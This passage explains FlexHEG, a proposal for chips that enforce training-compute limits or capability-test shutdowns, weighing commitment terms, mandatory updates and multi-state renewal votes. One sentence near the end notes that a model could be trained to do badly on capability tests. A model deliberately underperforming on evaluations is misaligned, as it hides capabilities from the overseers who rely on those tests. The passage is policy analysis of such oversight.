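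One possible rule would limit the total computing power used to train a model. Another would require capability tests during training and stop the run if the model exceeded a threshold. Petrie and colleagues suggest that states could use such limits as temporary guarantees if the danger of losing control of AI became acute. The chip's owner, a group of states or anyone in between could set and update the rules.

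A rule could then bind for a fixed term without a vote to keep it. Suppose two developers lock a training limit into their chips for a year. Neither can race during that year, so expecting the other to race afterwards can't lead either to break the pause early. If nobody has the power to release a developer from the limit, it also can't pay to get out, as it could with the investor's contract. Both developers will be tempted to race again when the term ends.

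A longer term leaves more time for the rule to become wrong. If the chance of that is 2% a month, it is about 6% over three months and 22% over a year. The rule also needs protection from whoever writes the chips' software. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might stop working unless they install an update, perhaps every three months. These updates could fix security flaws, but anyone authorized to issue them might also be able to loosen the limit.

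Required updates or expiring licences could reverse the usual default. If several states must approve each renewal, the chips stop when they can't agree. Suppose five states vote, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance of a shutdown is 41% if all five must consent and 8% if four are enough. A unanimity rule would let any one state force a pause or demand favours from the others in return for its consent.

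Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is technically feasible, but they acknowledge that several problems remain unsolved and that early versions may be less secure. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests, which is very hard to prevent. A compute limit avoids that problem, but it would be less effective if training became more efficient. The system would not control chips made without it, so each year of delay adds computing power that it cannot control. In late 2026, FlexHEG was still a proposal, and no AI developer had bound itself in this way.
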